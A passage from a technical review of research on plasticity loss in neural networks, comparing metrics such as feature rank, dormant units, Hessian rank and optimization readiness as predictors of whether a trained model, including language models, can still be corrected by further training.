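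That check can fail on Wang and colleagues' other construction, in which a network must sort 100 inputs into two classes of 50. Every input has features, and each hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 on one input and 0.01 on each of the 50 inputs in the opposite class. The network starts by giving every input a probability of 50%, so its errors are equal in size and opposite in sign for the two classes. For each unit, the 0.5 from its own input exactly cancels the combined 50 × 0.01 from the opposite class. The gradient over the full dataset is therefore zero, although the effective rank is about 98.6 and both energy ranks are 98. The features lack only one direction, the one that separates the classes. This result is weaker than the first because the gradients of individual examples are not zero. Training on small random batches would move the weights, and Wang and colleagues do not show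 that it would fail.

Both constructions are artificial. In the first, the inputs have nothing in common, so training on the other 98 cannot restore the lost features. Requests to a language model share words and pass through the same weights, so training on some of them might well restore features for others. The proofs show that high rank does not guarantee learning. They do not show how informative rank is on ordinary checkpoints, and they do not cover low rank.

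### Predicting the gain from the gradient

Developers could instead measure learning directly with the k-step gain, the share of the starting loss that k steps of training remove on average. A gain of 1 means training removed the whole loss, and a negative gain means training increased it. Wang and colleagues set the gain to zero if the starting loss is zero.

The k-step gain can understate learning because many losses cannot reach zero. No language model, for example, can predict every next word with certainty. If 100 steps take the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 and no setting of the weights could do better than 1.5, the k-step gain is only 0.25, even though the network has learned everything it could. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) therefore uses the share of the excess loss that training removes, where the excess loss is the loss above the lowest level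 the network could achieve on the task. In the example, this share is 1. This definition is hard to apply to large models because nobody knows their lowest achievable loss.

Measuring either quantity means training a copy of the checkpoint. Optimization readiness is an attempt to predict the gain from gradients at the checkpoint itself. It multiplies gradient strength, ‖g‖²/L, by reliability:

R = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

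Here L is the loss on the target task, g is the gradient over the whole task, and V is the average squared distance between g and the gradient from a random batch. Reliability is near 1 when the batch gradients are close to g and near 0 when V is much larger than the squared norm of g. For example, if g has a norm of 0.2 and V is 0.12, the reliability is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. If the strength is 1, the readiness is also 0.25.

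Wang and colleagues prove that the expected gain from one step is at least

α(1 − α)/β × readiness

The constant β limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The learning rate η enters through α = ηβ/R, which must lie between 0 and 1. If the slope stayed constant during a step, the step would lower the loss by η‖g‖² on average. Because the slope changes, the loss may fall by less, but smoothness limits the shortfall to a term proportional to η², which is larger when the batches are noisy. With a small enough learning rate, the shortfall is smaller than η‖g‖², so the loss still falls on average. If β is 2 and α is ½, a readiness of 0.25 guarantees that one step removes at least 3% of the loss.

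The theorem assumes that batch gradients are correct on average, that the loss is smooth in this sense, that the learning rate is below R/β, and that training uses plain gradient descent. The proof therefore does not cover Adam. ReLU networks are not perfectly smooth, because the slope jumps when a unit switches on, and nobody knows β for a large model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in their own experiments. Even so, readiness ranked small networks' checkpoints by gain more accurately than the label-agnostic metrics did in those experiments.

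For a warning system, a lower bound is less useful than an upper bound, because it guarantees progress when readiness is high, whereas developers want to know whether low readiness means trouble. Low readiness does limit progress in a single step, since the same smoothness assumption also implies that the expected gain is at most α(1 + α/2)/β times the readiness. But it may not limit progress over many steps. For example, a network might output the product of two weights, both starting at 0.01, when the target is 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the first step at a learning rate of 0.1 removes only about 0.004% of the squared-error loss. But both weights grow by about 10% a step at first, and almost all the loss is gone within 100 steps.

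### Spectral collapse

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory that covers many steps. It analyses a simplified ReLU network in which only the first layer's weights train and each input always activates the same units. The outputs are then linear in the weights, so the eNTK table K stays constant during training. If r is the list of errors on all the examples, each gradient step on a squared-error loss turns r into (I − ηK)r, where I is the identity matrix.

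Any list of errors can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of K, which are directions that K only rescales, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. After k steps, the error along an eigenvector is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ times its starting size, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, after 100 steps about 0.003% of the error remains along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, and 90% remains along one with an eigenvalue of 0.01.

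Prakash and colleagues call a direction fast if training shrinks its error to a chosen fraction γ or less within the allotted steps, which happens when

λ ≥ ε = (1 − γ^(1/k)) / η

They call the other directions slow, and the number of fast directions the ε-rank. If γ is ½ in the example above, ε is about 0.07. At least a fraction γ of any error in the slow directions will survive training. The network can therefore reach a target loss v only if

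γ × (size of the starting error in the slow directions) ≤ √(2v)

For a target loss of 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the slow part of the starting error can be at most 0.2.

This condition depends on where the error lies as well as on how many directions are fast. In Wang and colleagues' regression example, training can fail even when 98 of the 100 directions are fast, because all the error lies in the other two. If the error on a new task pointed in a random direction, the expected share of squared error in the slow directions would equal the proportion of directions that are slow, and the ε-rank would be a fair guide. But a correction targets particular behaviour, so there is little reason to expect its error to point in a random direction.

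The simplified model also cannot explain how a collapse happens under squared error, because K does not depend on the trained weights. Prakash and colleagues therefore use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and weight K by how sharply the loss curves as each output changes. The weighted table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian, which links the eNTK to curvature. With two classes, an example's weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. In their experiment with the simplified network, the ε-rank of the unweighted table stayed roughly flat while that of the weighted table fell along with accuracy. The fall must have come from more extreme predictions, because training can change only the p(1 − p) weights in the weighted table.

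An agent that needs correcting may be confident in its bad behaviour. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the curvature is tiny, but the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.99, close to its maximum. Learning can then be fast despite the low curvature. The cross-entropy version of the argument works best near a point where the loss is already flat. Elsewhere, the equations contain an extra term for this slope, and the rank condition may not hold.

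Prakash and colleagues also measured the Hessian's eigenvalues in ordinary nonlinear networks at the start of each new task. On the ImageNet sequence of two-class tasks, a network with standard training had a broad spread of positive eigenvalues at task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated ones were clearly above zero. A larger share of eigenvalues above 0.03 was associated with higher final accuracy. The association was similar on Permuted MNIST, in which each of 800 tasks shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Even a network that lost only about 1% of its accuracy had a narrower range of eigenvalues than those that lost none.

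Shuffling the pixels does not make the later tasks harder. Prakash and colleagues prove that, in the simplified network, shuffling leaves K unchanged in the limit of infinite width, because the random starting weights favour no pixel and shuffling preserves the dot products between images. The decline therefore comes from the earlier training.

The measurement was unreliable on the sequence of image tasks that grows from 5 classes to 100. By the start of the last task, the network has trained on 95 of the classes, so the Hessian has low rank largely because the network already fits most of the data. Developers could have the same problem if they measured curvature on a few corrective examples mixed with a lot of familiar data.

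The theory gives a condition for learning a new task, but Prakash and colleagues say their claim that collapse causes plasticity loss rests on experiments. In those experiments, networks kept the broad spectrum and the ability to learn when training rewarded high effective feature rank and penalised large weights. Rewarding feature rank alone did not prevent plasticity loss in any of the four test environments, so raising a metric does not necessarily preserve plasticity. The collapse was visible at the start of a task the network then learned badly, which could be too late for developers who need several tasks' notice. Prakash and colleagues had no results for language models.

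### Frozen and duplicated units

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) help explain why continued training does not repair the damage. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, they prove that some regions of weight space are traps that gradient descent cannot leave. One kind consists of frozen units, such as dead ReLU units, whose incoming weights stay fixed because they receive no gradient.

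The other kind consists of duplicated units. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same activation on every input and receive the same error signal, so each gradient step changes them identically and they remain copies. The individual weights can differ as long as certain sums match. Suppose a pair of duplicates feeds another pair, with weights of 3 and 1 into one unit and 1 and 3 into the other. Both receiving units get 4 times the same activation, and each gradient step adds the same amount to all four weights. If every hidden unit belonged to such a pair, training could change the weights in only about a quarter as many independent directions. Measuring feature rank would reveal the duplication, but counting dormant units would not.

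Gradient steps alone cannot separate duplicate units, whatever corrective data or labels are used. Frozen units are different, since unfamiliar inputs might reactivate them. A network with duplicates can still learn, but it behaves like a smaller network in which each set of copies is a single unit. That may be enough for many corrections.

The theorem requires exact copies or perfectly flat units, and exact copies are fragile. Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on small photographs, doubled their width by copying units, and continued training for 500 passes through the data. The copies stayed together under both plain gradient descent and Adam. In a simple fully connected network, however, one step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient started to separate them. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance, but did not move far. Weight decay can also break the symmetry,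 as can dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. The curvature around a trap determines whether a nearby network gets drawn back, but Joudaki and colleagues leave a full analysis open.

They also argue that ordinary learning pushes networks towards these traps, because compact, low-rank features often help on the current task. For inputs with a normal distribution, they prove that a nonlinear activation function increases one measure of rank unless every pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. A layer whose features stay low-rank should therefore contain near-duplicates. The proof covers a single pass through the activation function, so extending it to training is an informal step. As supporting evidence, they report that dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell in four types of network trained on 40 successive five-class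 image tasks.

### Why the proofs do not cover safety training

Liu and Mou prove a more hopeful result, that a network can keep its plasticity through an arbitrarily large change of task if the change comes in small enough steps. This might support introducing a correction gradually if the proof's two assumptions hold. The first is that the network starts in a bowl-shaped region of the loss, whereas large networks usually have flat valleys. The second is that each new loss is the old one after an invertible linear transformation of the weights. This makes the lowest achievable loss the same for every task, which need not be true when the new task is a correction.

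The other proofs also assume settings far from how a deployed agent is trained. Wang and colleagues' theorems concern supervised tasks with fixed labels, and their counterexamples use networks with a single hidden layer. Prakash and colleagues leave the theory of reinforcement learning to later work, although developers often use reinforcement learning for corrective training. The duplicated-units theorem extends to transformers, but only when the units are exact copies.

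All these results are about the loss on the training examples, but a correction also has to last and carry over to new situations. A network that is ideal for fitting examples can be very bad at generalizing from them. Suppose a network's eNTK has equal positive entries on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With a suitable learning rate, every direction is fast, so the network can fit any set of labels quickly. But teaching it to ask before deleting one log file would leave its response to every other request unchanged, so developers would have to train it on each situation separately.

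## Experiments on small networks and reinforcement learning agents

The counterexamples prove that a metric can mislead, but only experiments can show how often this happens in networks trained in ordinary ways. Researchers have run most of these experiments on small image classifiers and on agents that learn to play games.

### Dormant units in game-playing agents

Dormant units became a popular sign of plasticity loss through work on Atari games. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracked them in DQN, an algorithm whose network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers repeated their experiments from five random starting points and found that the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. They concluded that the agents were using less and less of their networks' capacity. Reinforcement learning was a natural place to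 look because a DQN agent's training targets keep changing even if the game doesn't.

Many things change steadily over a long training run, so a count of dead units that rises while learning slows could be a cause, a symptom or a coincidence. The count also depends on the data. On the image sequence that grows from 5 classes to 100, Prakash and colleagues found that the number of dead units fell over time, even though networks lose plasticity on this sequence. It fell partly because later test sets contain more kinds of image, which gives each unit more chances to activate. The count also started high because the program hides the outputs for classes that have not yet appeared, so in the early tasks the network overfits to the few classes it has, which sharply raises the number of dead units. The raw count was uninformative, so the researchers compared it with the count in a network that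 they reset for each task. Developers of an agent would need a similar baseline, since the agent's inputs change too.

Low dormancy does not guarantee good performance either. *PRIME* (2026) trained controllers for drones that provide emergency communications. The share of dormant units levelled off at 40–45% with a standard algorithm and stayed at about 10–18% with the paper's method, which periodically resets units. A variant of that method had almost the same low dormancy, but its performance dropped abruptly after about 2.5 million steps. Feature rank was also misleading, because it was higher with the standard algorithm (9–10, against about 7) without a matching gain in performance. The paper attributes this to noisy activations from dormant units.

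### Correlations that change sign

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to disprove common explanations for why networks lose plasticity. They turned image classification into a simple game in which the agent sees an image, picks one of ten actions, and earns a reward if the action matches the image's class. In other versions, the classes were random or only one class earned a reward. The images were either handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The team trained 128 DQN agents on different combinations of game, images and optimiser.

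Every 5,000 steps, they paused training and ran probe tasks, in which they trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on each of ten new sets of targets. They used the loss remaining after those 2,000 steps to measure plasticity. The targets were effectively random numbers, one for each image, so the probes tested whether the network could change its outputs in arbitrary directions.

None of the four metrics examined (weight norm, the rank of the weight matrices, feature rank and the number of dead units) had a consistent relationship with the measured loss of plasticity. Agents with larger weights had lost more plasticity when they trained on photographs, but slightly less when they trained on digits. For feature rank and dead units, the direction of the correlation depended on how the game gave rewards. The correlations were weak throughout, and in many settings there was none.

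Lyle and colleagues reason that a cause of plasticity loss should correlate with it in the same direction in every setting, so none of the four metrics can be the cause. But the reversals only rule out each metric as the sole cause, because a factor that does harm in one setting may be outweighed by something else in another. A warning sign doesn't have to be a cause, but reversals also make warnings unreliable. Developers who learned from networks trained on photographs that growing weights signal plasticity loss would misjudge an agent trained on digits. However, the study compared separate training runs, and a metric that is useless for comparing different agents might still help detect changes within one agent.

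Lewandowski and colleagues found reversals by changing only the activation function. Their networks had to memorise labels for 1,280 digit images, and the researchers reshuffled the labels at the start of each task. They compared ReLU, leaky ReLU (which lets a little of each negative input through, so that units don't die), tanh, and a network with no activation function at all, which is linear. Over the tasks in this test, the two kinds of ReLU network lost plasticity and the other two did not. Each of the usual explanations failed for at least one network:

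| Metric | Expected change as plasticity declines | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight updates | Falls | Rose with leaky ReLU, although the error was increasing |
| Dormancy | Rises | Did not track the loss of plasticity with leaky ReLU |
| Feature rank | Falls | Fell at first with tanh, although the error stayed constant |
| Weight norm | Rises | Levelled off with ReLU while the error increased, and kept growing in the linear network, which lost no plasticity |

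It is doubtful that the early drop in the tanh network's feature rank was a warning of plasticity loss. The network did eventually lose plasticity when the researchers ran the experiment for more tasks, but its feature rank stayed flat during that decline.

The weight norm was an even worse indicator in a later study. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, trained an 18-layer network on the sequence that grows from 5 classes to 100, using eight methods. With ordinary continual training, 50% of the units were dormant by the end. One of the supposed remedies ended at 62%, another at 19.5%, and the rest at 5% or less. Methods that left more units dormant tended to leave smaller weights, with a Spearman correlation of −0.95, where −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

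A dead unit receives no gradient, so nothing offsets the weight decay and its weights shrink. All eight methods used the same architecture and the same weight decay, so the overall size of the weights mostly reflected how much of the network was still active. An alarm triggered by growing weights would have flagged the healthiest networks. However, the correlation comes from only eight methods compared at the end of training, and it does not show how a single network's weights change as its units die.

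On the sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks, the same study found no such pattern. The size of the weights depended mainly on whether the network used batch normalisation (which rescales signals using averages over a batch), and followed no consistent order within either group. Effective rank was informative on ImageNet, where it ended at 92 with ordinary training and between 257 and 333 with the methods that combined batch normalisation and weight decay. It did not separate good methods from bad ones on the growing sequence, so a threshold chosen on one benchmark would have been useless on the other.

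### The case for curvature

Lyle and colleagues got their best clue from the learning curves on the probe tasks. The longer a network had trained, the more slowly and erratically its loss fell. If older networks were getting trapped, their loss would instead have fallen for a while and then leveled off at a high value. Slower learning would be fairly good news for corrections, since the network may still learn them if developers train it for longer.

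Erratic progress suggests a sharply curved loss. To find out whether training produces the curvature, the team compared two copies of a network, one trained by gradient descent on changing targets and the other changed by random steps of the same size. Sharpness on a probe task increased in both, but the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian grew much faster under gradient descent. Only the trained copy developed interference, in which reducing the loss on some inputs raises it on others. So the damage came from the direction of the steps as well as the distance the weights had moved.

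Lewandowski and colleagues argue for measuring the rank of the Hessian instead of sharpness. On four benchmarks built from digits, small photographs and ImageNet, the rank at the start of each new task fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed relatively constant when they did not. It also fell in the tanh network that eventually lost plasticity, even though that network's feature rank stayed flat. Penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved the Hessian's rank. No other metric did as well in their tests, but the results show only that the two declines coincide, and developers would need the rank to fall before plasticity does.

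Some plasticity loss happens with little warning. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, and the average adapts faster than the estimate. When a network has nearly mastered its task, both are tiny. If the task then changes, the gradient jumps, and for a few steps Adam divides a large number by one that is still small. With the usual settings, a weight whose gradient jumps from almost zero to a steady new value moves up to about 6.5 times as far per step as normal. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly gave digit images new random labels, such steps quickly killed most of the network's ReLU units. Different Adam settings prevented this. A correction is also a sudden change of task, so a careless one could conceivably cause the same damage in a network whose metrics had looked fine beforehand.

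Larger networks kept their plasticity better in both studies. But even when Lyle and colleagues widened a network until it filled a graphics processor's memory, it lost some plasticity on these simple games.

### Ranking checkpoints by how well they will learn

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on two benchmarks in 2026. They took many checkpoints, measured how much each one improved on a new task, and checked whether a metric ranked the checkpoints in the same order.

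In Slowly-Changing Regression, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones. Some bits are random for every example, while the others stay fixed for 1,000 examples, after which one of them flips and a new task begins. The network being trained has to predict the output of a second network, which never changes. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of five units each on 1,000 of these tasks in a row. For Permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks with shuffled digit images, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each on 800 tasks. They used Adam on one example at a time, with no weight decay or other protection, so that plasticity would decline. They did 20 runs of each benchmark and saved a checkpoint every five tasks, which gave 201 checkpoints per run on Slowly-Changing Regression and 161 on Permuted MNIST.

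They then trained each checkpoint on held-out tasks, 30 for regression and 10 for digits, and recorded the k-step gain after 1, 10 and 100 steps. Each step used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch of four examples. They repeated the training 128 times for each checkpoint and task to average out the noise. They then calculated each metric on the same held-out data and measured the share of checkpoint pairs that it ranked correctly.

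A further test used the checkpoints from Permuted MNIST on pixel-shuffled clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Metric | Regression, 1 / 10 / 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 / 10 / 100 steps | Fashion-MNIST, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 / 98.8 / 97.7 | 90.6 / 90.5 / 89.9 | 97.1 |
| Effective rank of features | 69.8 / 70.0 / 70.4 | 85.8 / 86.4 / 87.3 | 88.9 |
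| 99% energy rank of features | 68.9 / 69.0 / 69.4 | 82.8 / 83.4 / 84.4 | 85.9 |
| eNTK rank | 76.5 / 76.8 / 77.9 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hessian rank | 73.4 / 73.7 / 74.6 | 82.1 / 75.3 / 71.7 | 85.2 |
| Fraction of units not dormant | 67.1 / 67.3 / 67.9 | 34.6 / 37.7 / 39.1 | 53.4 |

Readiness scored highest in every test, but the accuracy formula penalises rival metrics that can take only a few values. It ignores pairs of checkpoints with equal gains and counts a pair as an error if the gains differ but the metric readings are equal. In the regression network, the last hidden layer has five units, so the energy rank of its features cannot exceed 5. If the 201 checkpoints were spread evenly over five ranks, about a fifth of the pairs would tie, and a metric that made no other errors would score only about 80%. Ties are probably not the main reason for the low scores, though,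 because effective rank varies continuously and rarely ties, yet it also scored only 70%.

On Permuted MNIST, dormancy scored well below the 50% that random guessing would give without ties. Either about three pairs in ten tied, or checkpoints with more active units tended to learn less. The second explanation would fit the sign changes that Lyle and colleagues found.

Readiness's near-perfect scores after one step are less impressive than they look, because with such a small learning rate the one-step gain is almost exactly the learning rate multiplied by gradient strength, one of the two factors in readiness. On Fashion-MNIST, gradient strength alone scored 96.9% and the plain squared gradient norm 96.5%. The results after 100 steps are a better test, and in those readiness led effective rank by less than three points on Permuted MNIST. Even 100 steps at this learning rate is very little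 training, and developers would normally use Adam for a correction, not plain gradient descent.

The clothing test shows that metrics can rank checkpoints on a kind of task the checkpoints never trained on. But Wang and colleagues calculated every metric on the clothing images, and for readiness they also used the labels. Such examples may be scarce when an agent needs a real correction. On the regression tasks, readiness was still the most accurate metric when estimated from only ten examples. On Permuted MNIST, estimates from 100 or 1,000 examples were worse, and for longer training they could be less accurate than feature rank calculated on the full 10,000.

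Developers also can't tell from a high ranking accuracy when to act. A metric that ranks three checkpoints correctly scores 100% if their gains are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, even though all three learn about equally well. It also scores 100% if the gains are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01, and the last checkpoint is nearly untrainable. To set an alarm, developers would need to know which value of the metric corresponds to an unacceptably small gain, and how often the alarm would miss a bad checkpoint or go off for a good one. On Permuted MNIST, some checkpoints with almost no gain had high readiness, and missing checkpoints like these matters most for safety.

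Developers also cannot treat a fresh network's reading as the healthy level. In these experiments, the gains rose quickly at first and declined only later, perhaps because learning the early tasks helped the networks learn similar ones. A network could therefore lose much of its peak plasticity and still learn better than it did at the start.

### Interventions on the network

If a metric measures something that matters for plasticity, changing it should change how well the network learns. Feature rank fails this test. Lewandowski and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards high-rank features. The rank rose as intended, but between the fifth and tenth tasks the network's error rose with it.

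A better metric is the firing rate of a ReLU unit, which is the share of inputs for which the unit is active. It is near zero for a dead unit and near 100% for one that copies its input. Robine and colleagues added an adjustable offset to each unit's input. After every batch, the program raises the offset slightly if the unit has been firing too rarely and lowers it if too often. Holding every unit's firing rate close to 50% increased accuracy on the ImageNet tasks by about one percentage point with ReLU and 0.3 points with GeLU. On six Atari games, the agent with this mechanism had the best score in four and tied for the best in two.

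However, a network can be healthy without a firing rate of 50%. The most accurate network on ImageNet used a form of normalisation that left firing rates spread over the whole range, and forcing its units to 50% lowered its accuracy by about half a point. Firing rates also differed between layers. With ordinary training, the first two layers stayed active while the later ones collapsed, so an average over the whole network would have understated the problem.

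Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, used an intervention to diagnose plasticity loss directly. They freeze the last layers of an agent's network, called the head, and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised head. The network's output becomes

old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of the new head (frozen)

At first the two new heads cancel exactly, so the agent behaves as before. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, so the only change is that the agent now learns with fresh weights. If an agent that had stopped improving starts to improve again, its old head had probably lost plasticity.

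The researchers tried this on 57 Atari games, adding the new heads after 25, 50 or 100 million frames. In Phoenix, the agent had stopped improving, and the injection doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent was stuck at about 2,800 points, and the injection made no difference. The researchers found that enemies start to arrive from the sides at around that score, so the agent needs to shoot left and right, which had been useless until then. Its problem was exploration, since it had not discovered that these actions had become useful. By the researchers' informal count, the injection brought a consistent improvement in 12 games, a minor one in 18, no noticeable effect in 24 and a decline in 3.

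Developers could use the same procedure on an agent that does not respond to correction by running the corrective training on two copies, one with an injection and one without. If only the injected copy learned, lost plasticity would be the likely cause. If neither did, the problem might be the corrective data. The test could miss lost plasticity in the earlier layers, whose weights it leaves in place, and fresh weights might help for other reasons. It also requires extra training and detects a problem only after it has occurred, so it is better suited to checking a warning from another metric than to providing the first warning.

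Nikishin and colleagues also tried an alarm that triggered the injection when the weight norm reached three times its initial value. The timing varied greatly between games. The alarm went off after about 20 million frames in Enduro, where injections helped, and never went off in 200 million frames in Robotank, where they did not. However, the average score over all the games was the same as with an injection at a fixed 50 million frames. The researchers also tried penalising large weights, but the best of six penalty strengths left the average score about the same, and stronger penalties made it much worse. Weight growth may have been a symptom rather than a cause in these agents, although the researchers note that the penalty could also have had harmful side effects that masked a benefit.

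### Making a chosen task slow to learn

Some researchers try to reduce trainability on purpose. Model immunization aims to make a downloadable model hard to fine-tune for a harmful task while keeping it useful and adaptable for other tasks. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) add terms to the pre-training loss that control the Hessian's condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) for these tasks. They report that the method worked on linear models and deep networks.

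A large condition number slows training because the steepest direction limits the learning rate while the flattest one needs large steps. If the condition number is 1,000 and the learning rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, about 90% of the error in the flattest direction remains after 100 steps.

But a high condition number alone does not guarantee slow learning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that the loss can still fall quickly if the gradient on the harmful task is large. Suppose the loss is ½(1000a² + b²) and the weights a and b both start at 1. The condition number is 1,000, yet one step with a learning rate of 0.001 removes 99.9% of the loss, because nearly all of it lies in the steep direction. The paper therefore recommends placing the model on a plateau, where the harmful task's gradients are also small. This agrees with the ranking experiment,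 in which gradient-based metrics did better than the rank of the Hessian.

The same mathematics applies when the chosen task is a correction. Immunization is evidence that changing curvature can slow learning, and that a network can become hard to train on one task while remaining trainable on others. If ordinary training ever made a safety correction harder to learn in this way, probe tasks on unrelated material would not reveal it.

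### A toy experiment on correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin tested correction itself, whereas all the experiments so far measured learning on ordinary or random tasks. They used an artificial classification problem. One learner stopped training at a fixed optimisation budget, and an uncapped learner continued to 2.4 times that budget. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave both the same limited corrective training and measured the improvement on held-out corrective examples. The capped learner improved by 0.0050 ± 0.0039 and the uncapped one by 0.0044 ± 0.0033, which is 12% less. A learner that had only just exceeded the budget improved by 0.0047 ± 0.0038.

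The difference of 0.0006 is far smaller than the error bars, and the tables don't give the number of runs or say what the ± figures mean. If they are standard errors, the result is indistinguishable from no effect. If they are standard deviations between independent runs, the difference would need roughly 290 runs of each learner to reach twice its standard error. The improvement per unit of weight change fell more, from 0.080 to 0.061, but if the figures are standard deviations, that drop would still need about 50 runs of each learner to reach the same threshold.

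The drop could be real if each pair of learners shared the same data and starting weights, because the variation between pairs would then cancel out. Robine and colleagues used such paired comparisons to detect differences of well under one percentage point. Wang, Dorchen and Jin report only separate averages, which do not allow that check. Their results are compatible with a small loss of correctability, no change, or a small gain. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also do not report dormant units, feature rank or curvature for these learners, so even a clear drop would not have shown which of these metrics could have predicted it.

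## Measurements on language models during long training

Most of the models that developers want to correct are language models, but until recently researchers had hardly tested whether these lose plasticity. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, saw plasticity loss on a language test called Permuted Shakespeare, but their model had fewer than a million parameters (weights and biases) and the text was synthetic. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, published a far larger test on ordinary text, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*

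### Eight languages, and a ninth as the probe

The experiments covered models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embedding layers. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then restarted the cycle with a new sample of English. The runs lasted up to 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

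At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it. The main training contained no Vietnamese, and none of its eight languages belongs to the same family as Vietnamese, so most of what the copy had to learn was new. They measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the loss curve, which is in effect the average loss during the Vietnamese training. A smaller area means faster learning. They also restarted the optimiser at the beginning of each task, so outdated running averages cannot explain slower learning.

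All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 5M and 12M models, the decline began right after the first cycle. The larger models improved at first, presumably because knowing other languages helped. The area fell by 0.5% in the 53M model and by more than 1.5% in the 314M model before it started to rise.

These effects are small. In the three smallest models, the area varied by 1.7% to 2% depending on which language the model had trained on just before the probe. The percentages compare each model with itself after one cycle, not with a fresh network, so they do not show plasticity loss in the strict sense that Lyle and colleagues defined. The 27M model passed its best point after about 80 billion tokens, but it did not learn Vietnamese more slowly than after the first cycle until 320 billion.

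To check whether the switches between languages caused the decline, the researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight. These models declined too, and again the smallest declined first. The 27M model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens with the mixture and after 320 billion with the cycles. This difference may not mean that the mixture slowed the decline, because the first probe, which set the starting level, came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture and after 40 billion with the cycles. After only 5 billion tokens, the model probably learned Vietnamese more slowly, so it would have to decline further to fall below its starting level.

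### A law for when the decline begins

To find the turning points more exactly, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added probes within the cycles, averaged each three neighbouring results, and took the lowest point of the smoothed curve. They then fitted a power law to the eight turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters outside the embedding layers, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins.

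| Model | Observed onset (tasks) | Observed onset (tokens) | Onset from the fitted law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12M | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27M | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39M | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53M | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83M | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106M | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314M | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 2.77 × 10⁷, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, the power law gives about 9 trillion tokens. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment had 314 million parameters. Even if the power law holds at larger sizes, the eight data points are scattered enough that a 95% prediction interval calculated from the reported fit runs from about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model.

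The team concludes from the exponent of 0.83 that larger models bring diminishing returns, since doubling the parameters delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. But with a standard error of 0.10, the exponent is only 1.7 standard errors below 1, so the data do not rule out an onset that grows in proportion to size. Even in that case, larger models would only postpone the decline. A power law predicted held-out models better than the three other formulas the team tried, with a typical error of 18 tasks against 25 for the next best.

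### What the metrics did in each model

The team tracked weight size, dormant units and attention entropy throughout training, and examined three models closely.

The 12M model lost the most plasticity of the three. Its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse. The share of lazy heads, which spread their attention almost evenly, rose only after its learning had begun to worsen. In the first layer, the attention of more and more heads collapsed onto a few positions.

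Weight growth is a doubtful early warning of a decline in learning. In the 53M model, the weights grew steadily over the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better at learning Vietnamese, and the decline began in the seventh cycle. But the 106M model's weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, as its learning deteriorated. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53M model and fell in the 106M model. In the 53M model's ninth layer, the heads collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

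The share of lazy heads was the most promising signal in the 106M model, where it rose before the decline. But in the 12M model, the same metric would have given a warning too late.

Dormant units increased in both of the larger models, mostly in one layer of each. More than 95% of the units were dormant in the eighth of nine layers in the 53M model, and nearly 80% in the tenth of eleven layers in the 106M model. All the layers in a model have the same number of units, so that one layer would add only about 11 percentage points to the share of dormant units across the whole 53M model, and about 7 points in the 106M model.

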